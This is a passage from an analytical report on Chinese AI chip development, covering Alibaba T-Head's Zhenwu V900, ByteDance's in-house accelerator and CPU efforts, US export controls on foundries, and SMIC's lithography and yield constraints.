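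His statements about the V900's schedule seem to conflict. On 20 August he said T-Head's "second-generation" chip would reach tape-out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). In November he said the V900 would begin mass production in the first quarter of 2027, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026).

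The second-generation chip is almost certainly the V900. It can't be the M890, because Alibaba was already selling supernodes built around that chip in August. The dates for early production and mass production can both be right, because after tape-out a foundry normally makes a small batch, which engineers test for faults before ordering large numbers. But a fault that forced T-Head to repeat the tape-out would probably push mass production past March. Eddie Wu expects clusters of V900 supernodes to be in large-scale commercial use in the second quarter of 2027.

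### What the V900's figures determine

According to Jessie Wu's *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026), the chip has 216 GB of memory, chip-to-chip bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second, and native support for the FP8 and FP4 number formats.

A chip's memory capacity determines the minimum number of chips needed to hold a model. Each parameter takes one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB or 1,000 GB. At 216 GB per chip, the model would need ten V900s at 8 bits and five at 4 bits. With the 810E, it would need 21 chips at 8 bits and 11 at 4 bits.

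In practice, a cloud company would use more than ten V900s. After loading the 8-bit model, ten V900s have 160 GB left to cache users' conversations. If a long conversation took a hypothetical 5 GB, the ten chips could hold only 32 at once.

Training needs far more memory. A common setup stores each parameter at two levels of precision, along with its gradient (which shows how to adjust the parameter) and two running averages based on past gradients. That comes to about 16 bytes per parameter. The table also includes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and a model with 10 trillion. *Alibaba builds its own AI stack* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Alibaba eventually wants to build models of up to that size.

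| Parameters | V900s for inference at 8 bits | V900s for inference at 4 bits | V900s for training at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 10 | 5 | 149 |
| 2.4 trillion | 12 | 6 | 178 |
| 10 trillion | 47 | 24 | 741 |

When a model is spread over several chips, the speed of the links between them also matters. During inference, the chips pass each other intermediate results from the model's layers. During training, they also combine their gradients. With the links at full speed, moving 10 GB takes 8.3 milliseconds at 1,200 GB per second and 14.3 milliseconds at the 810E's 700 GB per second. The arithmetic units may sit idle during the transfer. Chipmakers often quote a link's bandwidth as the sum of both directions, and if T-Head does so, a one-way transfer takes twice as long on both chips.

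Native support for FP8 and FP4 means that the V900 can calculate directly with numbers in these formats. A chip without native support can still save memory by storing a model at 4 bits, but it has to convert the numbers to a longer format before multiplying them, so its arithmetic is no faster. Developers use FP4 mainly for inference, because four bits allow only 16 different values, which are too coarse to record the many tiny adjustments made in training. FP8 is precise enough for some of the arithmetic in training.

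### How fast is it?

T-Head calls the V900 the most powerful Chinese AI chip in computing performance and says it is about three times as fast as the M890, according to Zhang (2026) in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*. T-Head did not give an absolute speed with either claim. The day after the launch, Downing (2026) noted in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that the company had not provided even a theoretical figure. Peddie adds that Alibaba has disclosed too little about the architecture, and too few standard benchmark results, for a direct comparison with Nvidia's chips. In the November call, Eddie Wu again compared the V900 only with the M890.

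For the V900 to beat Huawei's Ascend 950 (about 1,000 TFLOPS at FP8), the M890 would need more than 333 TFLOPS in the same format. For the V900 to beat the 960DT (2,000 TFLOPS), which is due in the quarter when the V900 enters mass production, the M890 would need more than 667. T-Head may therefore not hold the title for long, even if it deserves it now.

The factor of three also depends on the number format. If T-Head measured the V900 at FP4 and the M890 at FP8, the lower precision alone could account for a factor of two.

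### Supernodes and the 500,000-chip cluster

Alibaba Cloud already rents out M890 supernodes. They run two models with more than 2 trillion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is good evidence that the hardware and software work at scale, because models this large have to run on many chips at once. It is weaker evidence of speed or cost, since neither Zhang nor Jessie Wu reports how many tokens each chip produces.

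The V900 version will use a T-Head chip called the ICN Switch. A switch receives data from one AI chip and forwards it to another, so each pair of chips does not need its own link. Without switches, directly connecting every pair in a group of n chips takes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 499,500 for 1,000 chips.

The system also gives all the chips' memory a single range of addresses, so a chip can read from or write to another chip's memory much as it would use its own, although the data take longer to arrive. In an ordinary cluster, software has to pack the data into a message, send it and unpack it at the other end. T-Head says more than 1,000 V900s can work together as a single system. By the estimate above, that many chips have enough memory for the parameters of a 10-trillion-parameter model and the data structures used to train it. Training also produces intermediate results that take up space,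 so the real requirement is higher.

T-Head also makes other parts of the supernode, including a network card and a solid-state drive controller. It plans a later server processor, the Yitian 750, that will connect directly to Zhenwu chips through the same ICN links.

The most widely quoted number from the launch, 500,000 chips, is the stated maximum for a cluster of many supernodes joined by Alibaba Cloud's data-centre network. This is a limit of the network design, and no V900 cluster of that size can exist until the chip goes into mass production. T-Head had shipped only 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all kinds by April 2026, so a cluster of the maximum size would take almost as many chips as the unit had ever supplied. To make more, T-Head depends on a foundry and on scarce high-bandwidth memory.

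### The software release

In July 2026 T-Head open-sourced T-Head SAIL, the software stack for its Zhenwu chips. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that Alibaba extended the platform to supernodes and public cloud services at the same time. SAIL serves the same role for Zhenwu as CUDA does for Nvidia's chips and CANN does for Huawei's.

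With the source code, outside developers can find out why a program runs slowly and fix the problem themselves instead of waiting for T-Head. They still need a Zhenwu chip to test the fix, and most of them have to rent one from Alibaba Cloud. The release also came late. AIX财经 (2026) points out in *平头哥独立上市，阿里图什么？* that Nvidia and Huawei have had much longer to build up their software and partners. A developer told the outlet that companies choosing a new chip consider not only the price but also how many people the move will take, whether it will disrupt their service and who will help when something goes wrong.

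A company that rents Zhenwu chips to run its own model has to adapt its code, but one that uses a ready-made model through Bailian, Alibaba's model platform, does not, because Alibaba has already done the work. The software is therefore a bigger obstacle to selling chips outside Alibaba than to using them inside.

Alibaba's own models also regularly expose problems for T-Head's engineers to fix. Eddie Wu said in November that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). The V900 was not yet in mass production, so the training presumably relies on earlier Zhenwu chips. Wu did not say what share of the training they handle. He also said that Bailian serves models on Chinese-made chips, which could include other suppliers' products.

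### Shipments and customers

T-Head is one of China's larger AI chip suppliers, but it is well behind the two leaders. The research firm IDC, whose figures AIX财经 cites, gives these market shares by number of data-centre AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026:

| Company | Share |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
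| Hygon | 3% |

Nvidia's share is about 678,000 chips, which implies a total market of about 2 million and T-Head shipments of roughly 140,000. At that rate, T-Head would need about 21 months to supply a 500,000-chip cluster.

Alibaba's own figures suggest faster deliveries. It reported 470,000 chips by the end of February 2026 and 560,000 by April, an increase of 90,000 in about two months. If both sets of figures are right, T-Head shipped only about 50,000 chips in the other four months of the half-year. It seems more likely that the two sets define shipments differently.

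Estimates for 2025 vary even more. 虎嗅网's *估值相差370亿美元，平头哥上市，市场到底在争论什么？* (2026) puts T-Head's share of the market that year at about 16 percent, which is probably too high by IDC's method. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia and Huawei alone shipped at least 1.5 million chips in the first half of 2025. If they shipped as many in the second half, 16 percent of the market would be at least 480,000 chips, more than T-Head had delivered in total by February 2026. Caixin's *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said T-Head shipped more GPUs than any other Chinese company in 2025. This may be true if the count leaves out Huawei's chips, which are usually not classed as GPUs.

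Alibaba says that Zhenwu chips have served more than 650 external customers in over 20 industries. Early customers included the electricity company State Grid, the carmaker XPeng and the social media company Weibo. The customer count is a poor measure of chip sales, however, because it can include companies that rent a few chips for a short project.

In March 2026 Eddie Wu said that more than 60 percent of the T-Head chips in use at Alibaba Cloud served external customers. This figure measures who uses the chips, not who buys them from T-Head. If a carmaker rents 100 Zhenwu chips from Alibaba Cloud, all 100 count as serving an external customer. But the carmaker pays Alibaba Cloud and has no contract with T-Head, which earns its revenue by supplying the chips to Alibaba Cloud.

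### Revenue and the Hong Kong listing

By March 2026, T-Head's annualised revenue was on the order of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion). Alibaba has not said how much of this comes from inside the group. It now reports T-Head and its cloud business as a single segment, which had revenue of 48.4 billion yuan in the June quarter. At the March rate, T-Head would account for about 5 percent of that, so investors can't work out its results from the total.

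Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, has been more open than T-Head. Its prospectus shows that 61.5 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Baidu, down from more than 90 percent in earlier years. Outside Baidu, servers based on its chips won more than 1 billion yuan of business from China Mobile. 虎嗅网 concludes that the two units differ more in transparency than in the strength of their chips.

Investors may soon get similar figures for T-Head. The unit filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September 2026, and Alibaba disclosed the filing on 10 November. The exchange has cleared the spin-off but still has to approve the listing, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). T-Head will remain an Alibaba subsidiary. Rijo's *Alibaba wins waiver from giving shareholders guaranteed chip unit IPO shares* (2026) reports that Alibaba has not settled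 the size of the offering and has obtained a waiver from the usual requirement to reserve some new shares for its own shareholders. DoNews' *造芯8年送“子”上市，阿里拿下数百亿美元“大结果”？* (2026) cites a report, unconfirmed by Alibaba, that T-Head hopes to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027. T-Head had not published a prospectus by mid-November.

Without one, estimates of T-Head's value differ widely. In January, JPMorgan put it at $25 billion to $62 billion, or 18 to 44 times annual revenue. Nomura has too little separate information on T-Head, so it values T-Head together with Alibaba Cloud, using a multiple of about 8.5. Applied to $1.4 billion of revenue, that multiple would give about $12 billion. The source of the revenue matters as much as the multiple. If only half of it came from outside Alibaba, a price of $25 billion would be about 36 times outside revenue.

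The listing would help pay for an expensive programme. Alibaba had already tripled T-Head's capital in June, the first injection in more than three years, according to *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026). In the September quarter, Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan and its free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan, according to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

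Alibaba also wants T-Head to look more independent to customers and suppliers. Other cloud companies could be large buyers, but they compete with Alibaba and may not want to rely on it for chips. A listing only partly removes that concern, since Alibaba will still control T-Head.

Alibaba's own need for chips may be a greater obstacle to outside sales, because while V900s are scarce, Alibaba Cloud can't use any chip that T-Head sells to another cloud company. Eddie Wu said in November that cloud growth could slow from 53 percent to between 30 and 45 percent in the next year. Sean attributes this to the new US rule on remote access and to the wait for T-Head's chips to ship in volume. Alibaba may also lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, for which T-Head hopes to provide 40 to 50 percent of the computing power, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by 虎嗅网.

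## ByteDance's attempt to build its own chip

ByteDance is behind Huawei and Alibaba in AI chips. Its accelerator performed disappointingly in 2026, and the company is now developing a successor. Chen notes that ByteDance has never publicly disclosed progress on its chip designs. Most information about them comes from anonymous sources, and ByteDance has denied two of the main reports.

Shi Yunfeng joined ByteDance in 2018 and heads its AI chip team, which was formed in 2019, according to TechNode. He also leads the team for data processing units, which typically handle network and storage traffic in servers. *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) traces the company's chip efforts to at least 2022, when it began hiring in earnest. The 2019 and 2022 dates may both be right if a small team did the early work.

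In June 2024 ByteDance was advertising hundreds of chip-related jobs, according to a Reuters story in The Edge Malaysia. An anonymous source said the company was poaching top people from other Chinese AI chip firms. The story mentions no recruits from Taiwan or South Korea. By mid-2026 ByteDance's chip teams had more than 1,000 people, including over 500 working on AI chips and about 200 on server processors, according to 鲍 in *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产*.

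### How a systolic array works

ByteDance modelled its accelerator on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The main part of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each hold one parameter of an AI model, multiply it by an input and add the result to a running total. Inputs move through the grid from left to right and totals move from top to bottom, one cell per clock cycle.

Suppose a grid of four cells holds 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The 5 enters the top row, and the 6 enters the bottom row one cycle later.

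| Cycle | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left cell: 5 × 1 = 5 | Idle |
| 2 | Right cell: 5 × 2 = 10 | Left cell: 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 |
| 3 | Idle | Right cell: 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |

The results, 23 and 34, come out at the bottom. Because of the delay, the 6 reaches each cell at the same time as the total from the cell above, so the chip never has to store that total in memory and read it back.

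This saves energy because reading a number from memory usually takes more energy than multiplying it. Google's first TPU had a grid of 256 × 256 cells, which performed 65,536 multiplications for each list of 256 inputs. A chip that read both numbers from memory for every multiplication would make 131,072 reads per list. The grid reads each input once and passes it through 256 cells. It also has to read 65,536 parameters, but it can reuse them for a whole batch of lists. With 256 lists in the batch, the parameters add 256 reads per list, for a total of 512.

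The chip also needs less control hardware, since the compiler can work out in advance where every number will be. But its advantage over a GPU is much smaller than these counts suggest, because modern GPUs also have matrix units and reuse data.

A systolic array is less flexible than a GPU. If a model's matrices don't fit the grid, some cells do nothing. A 300 × 300 matrix, for instance, takes four passes through a 256 × 256 grid and uses only 34 percent of the cell positions. Small batches are also inefficient, because a single list of inputs takes 511 cycles to pass through the grid and each cell does useful work in only one of them. The array therefore needs a steady stream of inputs, which is harder to supply when users expect quick replies.

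Some work doesn't suit the array at all. Recommendation systems like TikTok's typically look up entries scattered across very large tables, which involves little matrix multiplication. A GPU's thousands of small programmable units can handle such work, as well as operations that nobody expected when the chip was designed. A TPU-style chip does this work on separate units, which are usually smaller than the array. Because ByteDance also develops the models, it can reduce the problem by choosing matrix sizes that suit its chip.

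### Reports of work with Broadcom and Samsung

The first detailed report of an advanced ByteDance chip came in June 2024. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that ByteDance was developing a 5 nm AI processor with the American chip designer Broadcom. TSMC would manufacture it, and the design would comply with US export restrictions. Design work was well underway, but tape-out had not started, and the sources did not expect TSMC to begin production that year.

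*TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom* (Huang, 2024) cites a more cautious Bloomberg source, one anonymous person who said the companies had discussed such a chip but had no deal. The same person said Broadcom already supplied an older 7 nm AI processor for ByteDance's data centres.

ByteDance told the Chinese outlet Yicai that the Reuters report was false (Lv, 2024, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Denies Reported Tie-Up With Broadcom on Advanced AI Chip*). ByteDance's denial of a partnership and Bloomberg's account could both be true if the companies had talked without reaching an agreement. ByteDance had yet to launch its own chip by February 2026, according to Mo and colleagues.

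That month, two anonymous sources told Mo and colleagues that ByteDance was in talks with Samsung to manufacture an inference chip. The project's codename was SeedChip, after Seed, ByteDance's AI research team. ByteDance hoped to receive samples by the end of March and to produce at least 100,000 chips in 2026. One source said production could gradually rise to 350,000. By comparison, Alibaba's T-Head had shipped 470,000 Zhenwu chips by the end of February.

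Samsung was an attractive partner because it both makes memory chips and runs a foundry. The talks covered access to memory chips, which were in very short supply. Samsung declined to comment, and ByteDance said the information about its chip project was inaccurate but did not elaborate.

### The 2026 chip and its successor

In November 2026, LatePost reported a tape-out and a shortfall. This supports earlier reports that ByteDance was developing an AI chip, but does not confirm their details. SeedChip and Samsung do not appear in TechNode's summary of the LatePost report.

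Neither the cause nor the size of the shortfall has been reported. The array may have run too slowly, the memory may have failed to keep up, or the software may have used the hardware inefficiently. Export rules limit how powerful a chip foreign foundries may make for a Chinese designer, but they are a poor explanation by themselves because ByteDance knew about such limits during the design and could have set its targets accordingly.

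Shi has submitted his resignation and is handing over his work, according to the same report. TechNode gives no reason for his departure and does not link it to the chip's performance.

鲍 gave a much more positive account in mid-2026, reporting that several of ByteDance's chips had worked at the first tape-out and that early ones were already in mass production and use. A chip can work at the first tape-out and still be slower than planned, but the claim about mass production is harder to reconcile with LatePost's report, unless it refers to a different chip. LatePost's account deserves more weight because it is more recent and more specific about the accelerator.

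ByteDance may change its approach for the next chip. Three anonymous sources told The Information that the company was developing an inference chip similar in structure to those of the American company Groq. Groq's chips keep a model's parameters in fast memory on the processor instead of fetching them from high-bandwidth memory beside it. This makes decoding very fast, but the fast memory is small. Groq's first chip holds 230 MB, so a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would need about 300 chips.

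The sources also said ByteDance was working with the Chinese startup InnoStar to build InnoStar's memory into the chip. InnoStar develops resistive memory, which stores data as differences in electrical resistance and can fit more data into the same area than the type Groq uses. Writing data to it is slower, but that matters little for inference, where the parameters rarely change. If the combination works, ByteDance could need fewer chips per model and less high-bandwidth memory. It is unclear whether this chip is the successor that LatePost mentions or a separate project.

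### The server processor and Qualcomm

ByteDance is also designing a CPU for its servers. AI agents have increased demand for CPUs, because an agent that searches files or tests a program needs an AI chip to run the model and a CPU to do much of the other work.

Supply is another reason for the project. Mo and Potkin, citing three anonymous sources, reported for Reuters in May 2026 that ByteDance buys its CPUs from Intel and AMD. Both companies had raised prices by 10 to 35 percent from one quarter to the next, and Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months.

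ByteDance was working on two versions of its chip. One uses licensed Arm technology, which has mature software. The other uses RISC-V, an open standard that any company can adopt without a licence. Developing both costs more but lets ByteDance compare them before paying for a large production run.

One of the sources said the project was at an early stage. A month later, a source told Chen that ByteDance had been using an early version of its CPU since late 2025. Both statements can be true if the first report was about the next-generation chip. ByteDance aims to finish the next-generation design by early 2027 and start mass production in the second half of that year. One source said tape-out could come sooner because demand was urgent.

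The schedule is tight. Industry analysts cited by 鲍 say mass production usually starts 18 to 24 months after a chip's design is final. If ByteDance finished the design in January 2027, mass production would start in July 2028 at the earliest.

Qualcomm is helping with the CPU and may help with other chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that ByteDance would buy millions of AI chips from Qualcomm for its agent software (Singh, *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*). Reuters could not verify the report. Even two million chips would be almost six times the upper figure for SeedChip. But each chip would have to stay within US limits on computing power, so the number of chips is a poor measure of the total computing power ByteDance would get.

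A separate source told Bloomberg that Qualcomm would also help bring a finished ByteDance design into production, according to Quartz (2026). The source's account does not identify the design, which could be the accelerator or one of the video-processing chips ByteDance also develops. In June, Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip design services to ByteDance* cited four anonymous sources on the talks. One said they concerned video chips, with mass production to start by the end of the year. Three said the outcome was uncertain.

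### The chips ByteDance buys

ByteDance depends on other companies' chips while its own accelerator is unfinished. It stockpiled several generations of Nvidia chips before US restrictions covered them, and allocated $2 billion to Nvidia purchases in 2023, according to an anonymous source cited by The Edge Malaysia. It also bought Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year.

A source told Mo and colleagues that ByteDance planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion) on AI-related purchases in 2026, with more than half going to Nvidia chips, including the H200, and to its in-house chip. It is uncertain how much ByteDance could spend on Nvidia chips in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of the Chinese market has effectively fallen to zero, while IDC put it at 34 percent in the first half of 2026.

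ByteDance can also use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. It doesn't publish how many it uses there, and the November 2026 US rule on remote access may make it harder to add more.

ByteDance has been adding Chinese suppliers of AI chips. Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said ByteDance was in talks with Iluvatar, a Shanghai chip designer. They expected Iluvatar to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mostly for inference, although the terms were not final. Iluvatar would become ByteDance's third major Chinese supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance was also considering Baidu's Kunlunxin chips. Three days later, Howard Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that, according to two anonymous sources, ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar chips at a favourable price.

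The order would matter far more to Iluvatar than to ByteDance. The brokerage Huatai Securities expected Iluvatar to ship just over 100,000 chips in 2026 and put the average price of its inference chips at 12,000 yuan. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost 600 million yuan, or less than 0.4 percent of ByteDance's planned AI purchases.

Custom chips from abroad could provide more. In October Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek's custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). The agreement was not final, and the volume was undisclosed. ByteDance could become the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom chip business, after Google. Manoj's *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres* (2026) notes that the report relied on anonymous sources and that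 Reuters could not immediately verify it.

ByteDance has the money to pursue several options at once. Its capital spending could reach $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, and $100 billion in 2027 if conditions are good. These figures also come from Bloomberg, cited in *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips* (Sunil, 2026).

In December 2026, ByteDance announced that it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. The Seed team expects the experience to help with larger training runs on the next generation of such chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). ByteDance did not name the chips or say how many it used or how long the training took. The chips probably came from another company, since ByteDance's own accelerator only reached tape-out that year and Reuters' sources described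 it as an inference chip. Huawei and Cambricon, ByteDance's two main Chinese suppliers, are the most likely candidates.

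## Who manufactures the processors

A Chinese company with a finished AI chip design can order the chip from a foreign foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung, or from a Chinese one. At 7 nm, the only Chinese option is SMIC. The foreign foundries have better processes and lower defect rates, but US rules limit what they can make for Chinese customers. SMIC can make more powerful chips for these customers than the foreign foundries are allowed to, but it doesn't have enough capacity to supply them all.

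### What foreign foundries may still make

Huawei used to be one of TSMC's largest customers. It was the only buyer of TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, one of the first buyers of its 5 nm process, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a Huawei phone chip. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

The October 2022 controls still allowed other Chinese designers to order chips below a performance threshold. The threshold was hard to enforce because foundries mostly relied on the customer's description of the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that a contract may bar the foundry from examining the design file, and that the file may not show the chip's performance anyway. A customer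 could also order less powerful dies and have another company package them into a chip above the threshold.

The Bureau responded in January 2025 with the presumption that advanced logic chips, broadly those made at 16 nm or below, are controlled. A foundry could overcome it in three ways:

- The designer is on an approved list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Designers from Taiwan and certain other countries could qualify provisionally. Since April 2026 that status has lasted 180 days and required an application for the list, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.
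- The foundry packages the chip outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and confirms the transistor count.

Companies headquartered in China can't join either list because, according to the Bureau, they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. They could still order chips below the limit of 30 billion transistors, but that is low for an AI processor. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion. TSMC's N6 process fits about 107.7 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion would take up about 279 mm². The two processor dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C together cover about 1,330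 mm².

Under the 2025 rule, a foundry could accept an assurance from MediaTek or Qualcomm, which are on the approved list, that a chip for ByteDance was below the performance threshold. Alibaba's T-Head does not have this option when it designs its own chips. A chip above the threshold would still need a licence.

The November 2026 rule is stricter. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), foundries can no longer assume that a customer's stated specifications are correct, and designers must prove that their chips comply. TSMC has reportedly paused 16 nm and 14 nm orders as a result. The pause affects processes that are about ten years old and threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. It could be short, since shipments may resume once designers provide the evidence.

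### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched a chip TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, according to anonymous sources cited in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipments to China of AI chips made at 7 nm or below. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but Washington put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

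Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million. Neither figure is official. The Reuters sources said TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply transactions worth at least $500 million, or about $170 per die. The Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC by April 2025.

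These dies could account for all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates shipments of 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, Huawei needed about 1.97 million dies over the two years, which would leave more than 900,000 of TSMC's dies unused. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, but its shipments in those years are poor evidence of how many SMIC could make.

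In October 2025 TechInsights reported that it had found TSMC dies in several 910Cs too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). *Innovation under Pressure* notes that China's commerce ministry has put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for its reporting on Huawei designs made at TSMC. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. The research institute Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stock in 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 should be a better test of SMIC.

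Huawei may have had other channels to TSMC besides Sophgo. Patel and colleagues believe that it used shell companies to get TSMC to make the switch chips for its supernodes and a 5 nm server processor, the Kunpeng 930. In August 2026 a member of Congress was still asking the government to enforce the checks on foundries' customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

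### How SMIC prints fine patterns without EUV

SMIC has three generations of 7 nm-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. It uses the newest, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above that of TSMC's N6. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as a development of SMIC's 7 nm technology that falls well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung, although some reports call it a 5 nm process.

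The fineness of a pattern depends on its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. In a single exposure, the smallest pitch a lithography machine (also called a scanner) can print is

pitch = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With λ = 193 nm and k₁ = 0.28, they can print a pitch of about 80 nm. An EUV machine with λ = 13.5 nm, NA = 0.33 and k₁ = 0.4 can print a pitch of about 33 nm.

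The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm. To make them with DUV light, SMIC has to print a coarser pattern and divide it:

1. A scanner prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 130 nm.
2. A deposition machine covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of each mandrel. The remaining strips are called spacers.
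4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the pitch is now 65 nm.
5. The factory transfers this pattern to a layer below and repeats steps 2 to 4, with the new lines as mandrels. The pitch falls to 32.5 nm.
6. More exposures mark where to cut the long lines into separate wires. The factory then etches trenches in the final pattern and fills them with copper.

One round of spacers is called self-aligned double patterning, and two rounds are called self-aligned quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found signs of quadruple patterning in the lowest layer of wires and in the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. The next two layers of wires looked consistent with double patterning. In TSMC's N6 process, double patterning is enough for the lowest layer of wires.

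Extra exposures take up time on the scanners, which are hard for SMIC to replace. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, assumed that a 7 nm wafer at SMIC needs 60 exposures and that a scanner can do 165 an hour. One scanner running nonstop for 30 days could then handle 1,980 wafers, and the 15 scanners they expected in SMIC's first 7 nm factory could handle about 29,700. If a finer process needed 70 exposures per wafer, the 15 scanners could handle only about 25,500.

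Every exposure also has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer. The scanner that ASML is allowed to sell to China has an alignment error of 1.6 nm, compared with less than 1 nm for its newest DUV model, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The gaps between wires in the lowest wiring layer of N+3 are only about 10 nm wide, so a 1.6 nm error is about a sixth of a gap. Two independent errors of that size typically combine to about 2.3 nm (1.6 × √2). The spacers line up with their mandrels automatically, but the scanner has to align the cuts and the connections between layers.

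More steps mean more chances for a stray particle or an uneven etch to ruin a die. If 100 extra steps each spoiled 0.1 percent of the dies, they would spoil almost 10 percent in total. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reports that Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects N+3 to have serious yield problems, mainly because of its fine wires.

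Making 5 nm chips without EUV requires extra processing, which Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, so the total processing cost would rise by 17 to 18 percent before accounting for any loss of yield. A subsidised industry can afford that increase, but a low yield also reduces the number of usable chips.

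SMIC can probably shrink its process further. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which dates from 2020. It would need quadruple patterning in more layers, so they expect it to be harder to develop than N+3 was.

### Why large dies are harder to make

Suppose defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. The share of dies of area A that have no defects is then

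yield = exp(−A × D)

The table applies this formula to a 300 mm wafer. The die sizes are Epoch AI's approximate figures for the Ascend 910C and 950, but the defect densities are illustrative. Each chip contains two processor dies.

| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Good dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | 41 | 96 |
| Two-die chips at 0.1 defects per cm² | 20 | 48 |
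| Good dies at 0.2 defects per cm² | 21 | 64 |
| Two-die chips at 0.2 defects per cm² | 10 | 32 |

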